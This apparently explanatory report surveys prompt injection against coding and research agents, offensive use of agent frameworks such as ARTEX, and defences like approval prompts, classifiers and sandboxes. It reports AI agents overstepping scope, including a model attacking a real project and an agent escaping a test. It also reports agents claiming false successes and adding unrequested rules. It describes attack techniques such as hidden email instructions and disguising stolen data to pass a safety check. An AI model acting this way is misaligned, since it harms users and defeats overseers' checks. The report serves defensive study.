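In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot in AIShellJack, the largest experiment on coding editors. They wrote 314 attacks covering 70 known techniques, including stealing passwords and creating user accounts. They placed each attack in a rule file, opened a real project and asked the agent to tidy the code according to the rules. An attack succeeded if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim.

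When Cursor chose the model automatically, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one project, the researchers also compared editors and models. With Claude Sonnet 4, 69.1% of attacks succeeded in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 76.8% or 73.9% in Cursor (the paper gives both figures) and 41.1% in Copilot. Both models were easier to hijack in Cursor than in Copilot, so the scaffold matters here as well.

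These rates don't show how likely a user is to suffer an attack today. Liu and colleagues let both editors run every command without approval, used models available in May 2025, and ran each test only once. They also counted attacks that the agent started but didn't finish as successes. When they checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion. On the other hand, they used plain, undisguised language, which a real attacker might improve on.

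The wording of the planted text mattered much more than the wording of the user's request. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded under each of five versions of the user's request, but two changes to how the planted text presented the action reduced the successes to zero and one. Even these older models therefore resisted badly framed attacks, but an attacker can test different versions on their own copy of the product before using one.

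Requiring approval for commands doesn't stop every attack. In another 314 tests, Liu and colleagues told the agent to write the harmful commands into the program it was working on. In 88.2% of those tests, the resulting file contained code matching the attack. A developer who then runs the program also runs the attacker's commands, and no approval prompt appears because running the program is ordinary work.

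*Takedown* shows how attackers can combine small flaws in a product, though it gives no success rates. Lee and colleagues found 15 security issues. By chaining them, they could run any command through five of the eight agents and steal files from anywhere on the computer through four, all without the user's approval. One agent kept its approval setting in the project folder, where planted text could make the agent switch it off. In another, the model's output set whether each tool call needed the user's approval, so an attacker who controlled that output could remove the requirement.

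Many of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes that vendors can correct. Two of the 15 had received an official vulnerability number and a fix by the time of the paper. But the researchers reported some other problems that the vendors called intended behaviour, because the attack begins with something the user does. Asking an agent to read a web page is such an action, so this reasoning would excuse a large share of prompt injections.

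### Attacking an agent that looks for attacks

In 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation critical of the AI industry, published Friendly Fire, an experiment that attacked agents a user had asked to check a program for security problems. The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map, and added a harmful program disguised as part of a security checker. The library's documentation recommended running the checker.

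A user then asked the agent to test the library's security. The researchers used Claude Code in auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5 and its automatic reviewer. The agents read the documentation, examined the checker, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source code it supposedly came from, but they ran it anyway.

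The documentation made a false claim about a tool but never told the agent to disobey the user. Running a project's own security checker is a reasonable step in a security review, and a careless human tester might have done the same. The attack is hard to filter out because the text contains no suspicious command. Claude Code's classifier, which doesn't receive the contents of files, may have let the action through because it had only the user's request for a security test and the agent's call to run something that looked like one.

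AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but doesn't report the number of runs or the share that succeeded. The experiment used one library, ended once the harmful program had started, and didn't test whether a sandbox would have contained the damage. Still, it shows that using an agent to review unfamiliar code can be riskier than leaving the code unopened, because the review caused the code to run.

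Cruder attacks are less effective. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, was reported to have hidden an instruction in it for AI agents to delete the tool's tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents didn't.

### Cline's build pipeline

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Claude to sort new issues in their GitHub repository. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start Claude by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands. The issue's title went straight into the prompt.

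On GitHub, the agent could read the repository and edit issues, but it couldn't change Cline's code. However, it shared a cache, which stores files to speed up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan worked out that text planted in an issue title could make the agent replace files in that cache. The nightly job would then load the attacker's files and expose the credentials for publishing Cline. On a copy of the repository, the agent followed the planted text in every attempt.

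Anyone who checked only the agent's own permissions would have missed most of the danger, because the valuable credentials belonged to a different job that trusted files the agent could alter.

The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach Cline, but got no answer until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours.

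The one addition in the altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine. Cline says no user data was taken. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity estimates the altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times, though a download doesn't necessarily mean that a person installed it. The attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware.

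Cline confirms both the flaw and the misuse of its credential. The intruder probably came in through the issue-sorting agent, but nobody has established this. The researcher calls it the most obvious path and found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he also says the entry point is unclear.

### A deep research agent that leaked emails

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent when it is connected to a user's Gmail. Radware sent the user an ordinary-looking work email containing instructions for the agent, which could be hidden, for example as white text on a white background. The attack started when the user asked the agent to research that day's emails. The agent read the planted email, took an employee's name and address from another message, and sent them to the attacker's server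 by opening a web address that contained them.

The user didn't have to click anything. The leak also came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own network would have seen nothing unusual.

Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious. The researchers then studied the agent's visible reasoning, learned which tools it had and revised the email until the attack worked. The final version had the agent disguise the personal data before sending it, so that it looked like a harmless string of characters to a later safety check. Radware reports that this version worked in every test but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

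Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. Radware's account mentions no victims, and the company sells security products, including one for agents. The account is useful mainly for showing how quickly a determined attacker can go from being refused by an agent to succeeding reliably.

### A small chance over many documents

Most documents an agent reads are harmless, but agents read a lot of documents. As a made-up example, if one document in 1,000 contains an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, each document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hijacking the agent. The chance of at least one hijacking in *n* documents is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 1% for a research report based on 100 documents, 39% for a company whose agents read 5,000 documents, and 86% for one whose agents read 20,000.

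This calculation assumes that the outcome for one document doesn't affect the chances for another. That is probably untrue of real attacks, because an attacker may copy the same text onto many pages, and an agent that resists one copy will probably resist the others. For the same average rates, the agent is then less likely to be hijacked at all, but successful hijackings tend to come in groups. Averages are also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose what the agent reads, as Radware did by sending an email.

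A defence that cut the success rate of attacks from one in ten to one in 1,000 would reduce the chance of at least one successful attack over 20,000 documents from 86% to about 2%. But that holds only if attackers keep using the attacks the defence was built to stop.

### How defences fare when attackers adapt

Many defences use a detector, a program or second model that looks for malicious instructions in text before the agent acts on it. Maloyan and Namiot cite Nasr and colleagues for figures on six detectors. In the original evaluations, each detector let through fewer than 12% of attacks, and the best let through fewer than 3%. When attackers could repeatedly revise their text based on what got through, between 78% and 93% of attacks succeeded.

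The review's exact numbers are doubtful. Elsewhere, it says that attacks on all 12 defences tested by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time, which doesn't match its own table. It also misreports AIShellJack by presenting 41% and 84% as the success rates for two kinds of attack, when they are the lowest and highest rates across editors, models and projects. It presents data theft as the most successful kind, but data theft had the lowest success rate of the 11 kinds, at 55.6%. The broader finding is more credible, because Radware also went from failure to reliable success by adapting its attack.

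Developers also train models to resist planted instructions. Maloyan and Namiot cite Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, blocked 88% of injections in the company's own test. That result is too old to indicate how well current models do, but even a high blocking rate can be inadequate. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72).

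Friendly Fire is more relevant to current products because it used newer models with the automatic reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend for long tasks. Its attack succeeded, which suggests that better training and a second model still leave gaps, but the paper gives no success rate to show how large they are. The shift towards automatic review has also made some earlier assessments out of date. In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot rated Claude Code the least vulnerable of five coding tools, partly because it required the user to confirm tool calls. Auto mode, which Friendly Fire used, drops most of those confirmations.

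Other designs try to limit what planted text can do even if it fools a model. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted text but can't call tools. According to a review by Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Progent, which checks tool calls against programmed rules, cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. Maloyan and Namiot don't report how either system performed against attackers who adapted to it.

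Separating instructions from data also has limits in coding. Lee and colleagues point out that it can't protect against a malicious rule file or tool description, because the agent is supposed to follow those. The attack in Friendly Fire would be difficult to stop for a similar reason. A user who asks for a security test might well want the agent to run the project's security checker, so a plan based only on the user's request could still include the harmful step.

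The AI Now Institute thinks developers can't fix the problem in the model. It advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It doesn't think human approval is enough, because people who review many requests pay less attention and may not recognise an attack. Anthropic's finding, mentioned earlier, that users approve the great majority of permission requests is consistent with this. The advice makes sense for a power station, but most software depends on code written by strangers, so ordinary developers who followed it would lose much of what makes a coding agent useful.

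## What happens when attackers use these agents?

Since 2025, both criminal and state-backed attackers have also run agents themselves. Some use ordinary coding agents, while others use penetration-testing agents that developers published for authorised work.

### Coding agents as hacking tools

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers gave the agent standard hacking tools, told the model that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The model also exaggerated its results, sometimes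 reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery.

Some security researchers doubted the report because they couldn't check it. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders look for the same intruder. It also corrected its announcement, which had claimed thousands of requests per second, to say that the attackers made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic could see what its own model was doing, so it was well placed to describe the attack, but it also had an interest in making the model look powerful and its monitoring look effective.

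A smaller case from 2026 is better documented. Trend Micro, a security company, analysed 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking hacker who used Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. According to The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026), the hacker posed as an authorised tester and controlled eight computers at a dental clinic by typing requests in Russian. The agent moved the hacker's control server to a new design in six minutes, fixing errors along the way, and suggested improvements 59 times without being asked. The logs support Anthropic's general claim that a coding agent can do much of the work of an intrusion, but they can't confirm the details of GTG-1002, a far larger operation.

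### The release and withdrawal of ARTEX

Penetration-testing agents come with planning and attack tools already connected. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a suspected Chinese group using two of these agents, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. ARTEX, the agent that has drawn the most attention, came out two months later.

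A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026 as open-source software for authorised tests. Attackers were using it by August. On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to break into a South Korean finance company. The developer denied involvement and withdrew the code the next day.

By then, GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). That number may overstate interest in ARTEX. The project had only an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), according to an FBI notice of 13 November summarised in gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026). Projects usually collect more stars than copies, so automated copying may explain much of the difference.

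The withdrawal had little effect on the supply. In November, the security company Infrawatch found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The same month, the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a version called ARTEX Pro. Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks.

It is hard to tell how many people use ARTEX to attack others. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to anyone. About 650 sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so the number of separate users is probably much smaller. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that 155 of the machines also ran something else that Censys classes as a threat. Neither 1,465 nor 155 is a count of attackers, because legitimate testers use some of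 the same tools and attackers can hide their panels.

### How ARTEX organises an attack

ARTEX is a scaffold with no model of its own. The operator connects it to one or more models, then states the targets and the aim. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis, describes the steps that follow.

One model breaks the aim into goals that ARTEX can check. A planner reads a shared record of the agents' findings and issues short instructions. Workers carry these out with a command line and attack tools, and add what they learn to the record. Each addition prompts the planner to choose the next step. The cycle continues until the agents reach the goal or a preset limit, and a reporter writes up each flaw with the steps to reproduce it.

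The shared record is a knowledge graph, a database of items and the connections between them. If one worker finds an old staff portal and another finds a leaked password, the record can connect both to the same company. The planner can then assign a worker to try the password on the portal, even though neither of the first two workers saw both clues. A shared record is a sensible way to prevent the loss of information that Deng and colleagues saw in long attacks, but nobody has tested how much it contributes to ARTEX's results.

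ARTEX's operator can choose almost any model, including open ones altered to remove their refusals. ARTEX can also switch providers automatically when one's quota runs out. Microsoft therefore warns that no single provider's safeguards limit ARTEX and no single company can see all of its activity, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). The FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on the Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are capable and cheap. It saw no sign of guardrails when the attackers described their work as penetration testing.

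ARTEX has rules for keeping agents within scope, but nothing in the software technically enforces them, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions (cited in Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). This lack of enforcement makes little difference to attackers, who choose the scope themselves, but it matters more to honest users, such as the researcher whose ARTEX agent escaped a test and broke into a system at the software company WorkOS.

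### Who has used ARTEX, and with what result?

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it. They include Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group best known for breaking into American phone companies, and two groups tied to North Korea. The list shows that ARTEX has spread among experienced attackers, but not whether they succeeded with it. Published figures for both targets and results exist for four campaigns.

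| Campaign | Targets | Reported result | Known human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Over 200 organisations in 11 days | Activity after a break-in confirmed at nine; about 140 compromised on a looser count | Gave instructions at decision points |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, after a breach at ConnectWise | Sign-in attempts at over 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems | At least 162 compromised | No detailed account |
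| A Chinese-speaking criminal | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed | No detailed account |
| Thieves of Apple signing certificates | Ten online services | Over 300 certificates stolen, of which three passed checks | Checked progress and adjusted priorities |

Both results for Vapor Panda come from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations in its own report, but it told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attack succeeded. The success rate was under 5% based on the smaller figure and about 70% based on the larger one.

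Accounts of the ConnectWise case also confuse attempts with break-ins. ConnectWise sells backup software, and its customers were the real targets. In gHale's summary, the FBI says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of them. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) cites the same notice for more than 2,250 attempted sign-ins, not successful ones. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that Huntress, another security company, found at least 162 compromised customers. That is about 7% of 2,250, so it is much more plausible that the FBI's figure counts attempted sign-ins.

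The certificate thefts also involved a lot of activity but yielded little of value. Apple developers use these certificates to sign apps, so a thief could use a valid one to distribute software outside the App Store. The security company Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX installations and read the attackers' instructions and records of the agents' actions. Fewer than 1% of the stolen certificates passed its researchers' checks. Check Point also found that the agents still failed and claimed false successes, as GTG-1002's agent reportedly did.

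People still played an important part in the espionage attacks. Vapor Panda's agents did the technical work, but they relied on keys supplied by their human operator. The operator gave them a 2022 export from a Greek government body's mail server, which contained old keys. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the agents used those keys to read mailboxes. The operator also supplied another key that helped them reach the internal network.

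Other claims are harder to assess. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which thieves took about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* links ARTEX to data thefts at three American intelligence agencies, but says only that the attackers, who remain unidentified, "apparently" used it.

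### One hacker and 1,200 websites

Cairn, another open-source system, coordinates several agents to solve problems of any kind. Its author says it was never meant for hacking. In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen copies that hackers had left open to the internet, and watched what the agents did.

The busiest hacker, a Chinese speaker, targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, giving the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and compromised those of more than 100 companies, according to *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. The agents must have worked on many sites at once, because 100 break-ins of that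 length would take more than three months one after another.

Fagerland estimates that the hacker used about $5,000 worth of model tokens. That comes to about $4 per attempt, or $50 per successful break-in, counting the money spent on failed attempts. The estimate leaves out the hacker's own time and any servers.

In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They searched public records for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to run commands on its server. Fagerland said an unskilled hacker could not have done this.

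The figure of 100 break-ins comes from the agents' activity records, and agents often overstate their successes. Reuters used the records to identify victims and contacted them. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attackers had reached a separate site that held only product support information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive data, while the engine maker Cummins was still investigating. Most of the others didn't reply. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, so it's unclear how many of the break-ins were serious thefts.

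### Are the attacks fully autonomous?

Six weeks before Fagerland published his findings, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous attack pipelines in the wild. This doesn't really conflict with his findings, because Google's September report covers April to June (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026) and the Cairn campaign began on 25 September.

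In the most automated attack in Google's September report, the attacker had already broken into the first organisation's cloud systems before using a coding chatbot to build a group of agents there. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the agents managed the scanning for flaws, fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without help. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours, and stole thousands of credentials.

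In November, Google reported its first case of attackers finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google discovered on an exposed server. When developers announce a fix for a popular web application, the system compares the old and new code to find the flaw, then writes and runs an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims.

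Google doesn't think this means fully autonomous attacks have arrived. The same November report predicts sophisticated ones within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Rohit Nambiar, a Google researcher who helped write the company's analysis of ARTEX, told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement (*ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*).

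Much of this disagreement is about what counts as human involvement. The Cairn hacker was involved if choosing the targets counts, but Fagerland thinks nobody had to do anything after the start. Vapor Panda's attacks involved a person by either definition, because the operator kept giving instructions. So did an attack on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that the security company Kaspersky investigated. There, people broke in by hand and installed a connection to an agent called CyberStrikeAI only about two weeks later.

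The number of human decisions per victim is more informative than the label. GTG-1002's operators reportedly made several decisions in each campaign, whereas the Cairn hacker wrote one short set of instructions for more than 1,200 sites.

### What has changed for attackers?

Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, whose agents try weak passwords, exploit ordinary website flaws and read keys left in a settings file. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike likewise told Korea JoongAng Daily (*China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*) that the main danger was the greater speed and scale of existing methods.

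The clearest evidence is that agents speed up attacks. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data from a victim's cloud storage in five minutes. Storm-0940 got from its first attempt to privileged access in under three hours. CrowdStrike says human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. This comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage, because many of their commands are trial and error, and a person who knows which command to use needs fewer.

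Costs have also fallen, though they vary a lot. The $50 cost of a Cairn break-in would buy 50 minutes of a professional tester's time at the $60 hourly rate that Lin and colleagues used. An attack on a small shop could therefore be profitable even if the stolen data were worth only a few hundred dollars. Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. Those tokens would cost $140 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million, but $4,200 at $3 per million. The choice of model can therefore affect which targets are worth attacking.

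Some attackers avoid even that expense. Amazon found ARTEX agents stealing keys to AI services and using them to pay for their search for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). In other cases handled by Google's investigators, thieves ran up more than $100,000 of charges on a victim's account in a day.

The evidence about skill is weaker. The FBI warns that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks on many targets. The short Cairn instructions and the clinic hacker's reliance on an agent for debugging support this. But a short instruction doesn't show that its writer was unskilled, and Vapor Panda was an experienced group before it adopted ARTEX. To measure how much difference agents make, researchers would need to know what the same people could do without them, and the published cases don't show that.

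Defenders may also have less time to install fixes. A system like exploit_agent uses a published fix to work out the flaw, which endangers anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Google found that reported flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attacks on flaws with no available fix reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Better searching by defenders could explain part of the rise in reported flaws. Some AI-written exploits don't work. After one pair of fixes in October, hundreds of these appeared online, and security staff had to check them.

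### How target owners can defend themselves

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that these agents are easier to detect than a careful human intruder because they send a lot of traffic and interact with almost everything they find. In one example from Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to* (2026), Storm-0940 produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. By default, ARTEX does nothing to hide such activity. The NCSC warns that later systems may be harder to detect.

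An attack's noise helps defenders only if somebody acts on it in time. Suppose a security team takes 30 minutes to investigate an alarm raised at the start of an attack. The team would still have two and a half hours to intervene in a three-hour attack, but in a five-minute attack the data would be stolen before it finished investigating. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI has the same concern. For the fastest attacks, the system's owner has to remove the opening beforehand or have software block the intruder automatically.

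Cancelling leaked credentials is probably the best first step. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents that search GitHub for application secrets and use them to act inside the victim's organisation. GitGuardian, which sells tools to find such secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones on public GitHub pages in 2025. About 64% of the working secrets it found in 2022 still worked four years later. An agent can test old secrets with little effort, so an owner should cancel an exposed one without waiting for evidence that somebody has used it. Deleting it from the page isn't enough, because an attacker may already have a copy.

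Attackers also succeed against systems that their owners have half forgotten, such as supplier portals and old staff tools. The FBI and Microsoft both advise organisations to list everything they have on the internet. A second login factor protects an account even if an agent guesses the password. Microsoft also recommends limiting how many requests one client can send. That slows an agent down, but ARTEX users often change their network addresses, so a limit per address won't stop a determined attacker. After a break-in, restricting which outside addresses a web server can contact can stop the intruder from downloading more tools or sending data out.

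Decoys are particularly useful against this kind of attacker. A false server or password has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of an intruder. An agent that tries everything is likely to touch one. Microsoft also describes "fake wins", false evidence that leads an agent to conclude it has reached its goal and can stop. It reports that decoys reduced the attack traffic that reached real systems, though it sells decoy software and so has an interest in that result. An attacker's agent with a better checker could defeat a fake win, but alarms from false passwords should remain useful.

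Ordinary monitoring software still works too. Kaspersky notes that the model runs on the attacker's side, while the victim's machine receives familiar commands. Vapor Panda's operator evidently took such software seriously, since they told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's. If most of a network is monitored, an agent may therefore go to the part that isn't.

### Should developers publish these tools?

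Supporters of open release can point out that security testers have relied for years on published tools such as Metasploit, although criminals use them too. Small organisations can't always afford a professional test, and owners who run an agent before attackers do can fix what it finds. WorkOS now uses ARTEX to test its own internet-facing systems. Open code also lets defenders study a tool and learn what traces it leaves.

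Opponents can cite ARTEX itself, which attackers began using within weeks. The developer's statement that it was only for authorised tests didn't stop them, and the developer couldn't withdraw the code once people had copied it. Stronger scope checks might have prevented accidents by honest users, but an attacker can delete a check from open code.

Attackers and defenders also benefit unequally from these agents. A defender has to fix a flaw in every affected system, which may take weeks of human work, while an attacker needs only one system that still has it. Publishing a tool that finds flaws faster helps defenders much less if repairs remain slow.

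Keeping ARTEX private wouldn't have prevented all of these attacks. Attackers were using Hexstrike before ARTEX existed, and Google found a Chinese group building its own system. But releasing ARTEX openly may have made the attacks happen sooner and spread them to more people. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks with agents in September and 126 in most of October. It's unclear how much of this increase was due to ARTEX's release, because cheaper and better models were spreading at the same time as ARTEX, and investigators had learned what to look for. The reports also don't include a count of the flaws that legitimate users found and fixed with ARTEX, which would be the main evidence in favor of releasing it.

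## Which limits on access and autonomy work?

An operator can limit an agent with written rules or enforced ones. A written rule is text in the prompt or a rule file, such as "use only the test database". It works only if the model follows it. An enforced rule is part of the software around the model. For example, if the agent's password opens only the test database, a request to the live one fails whatever the model outputs. Enforced rules can still fail if the software is flawed or misconfigured.

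### Written rules

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a one-page rules file and a gate on coding agents. The gate was a filter with no model in it, placed between the agents and the service they were using. Three agents worked on small projects that offered forbidden shortcuts, such as an old web address marked "do not use". In 90 runs with the gate, agents attempted a forbidden request five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 45 runs with neither the gate nor the rules file, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

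The filter unsurprisingly blocked the requests Dhuri had built it to block. The more useful result is that an agent sometimes tried to make such requests even with the rules in its context. The difference between two attempts and three is too small to show whether the rules helped, and because of a script error, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate on these web requests. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who ran each combination once.

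The rules file also had a drawback. One of its rules required protection against processing the same request twice, which wasn't part of the tasks. Codex added the protection, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents in that part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points.

A model can also break a rule by wrongly predicting what its action will do. Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a web form without submitting it, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). The model pressed a button that it predicted would open one more confirmation screen, but the button submitted the form.

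Other violations are harder to excuse as mistakes. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built, whose only solution was outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. But AISI found that Mythos 5 continued its attack on a real open-source project even when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

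Written rules still help with some models. When Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's attack on a real company and added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead with the attack much less often. Rules also take little effort to write, and they supply information that enforced limits may need. For example, a classifier can't determine whether an action exceeds the user's request if the request is vague.

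### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can catch errors that a person would recognise, such as a deletion in the wrong folder, but it takes time and depends on the person reading it.

Anthropic tested whether people read the prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

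These are Anthropic's own figures. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. That could explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were equally low at the start. The decline may instead have appeared because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. An operator who wants people to pay attention should probably ask them about a few important actions instead of every command.

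### Automatic approval

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one re-checks whatever the first flagged. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved.

Anthropic published all the results in this table, including those from outside testers.

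| What the classifier had to judge | Who ran the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Anthropic, through a research vendor | Blocked 89% |
| 52 real cases of agents overstepping their task | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by staff | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% |
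| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, a British AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday accidents, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite a project's history.

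The human testers would have added little to the classifier's protection. They rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so the two together would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic approval. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. The AI Now Institute's attack, described earlier, got past both companies' reviewers.

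Automatic approval seems clearly better than prompts that people accept without reading. Anthropic doesn't claim that automatic approval is better than careful review, and recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

### File and network isolation

Isolation limits the damage when the model or its reviewer misjudges an action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read. If its file access is unrestricted instead, it could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

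Claude Code's built-in sandbox, like the Codex sandbox, restricts only commands. Anthropic notes that file tools, external tool servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's machine. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine restricts those as well.

Isolation takes work to set up, because someone has to configure every new file location or website the agent needs, but it leaves people with fewer actions to approve. Anthropic's *Making Claude Code more secure and autonomous with sandboxing* reports 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use. That figure measures convenience, not how many attacks or accidents the sandbox stopped.

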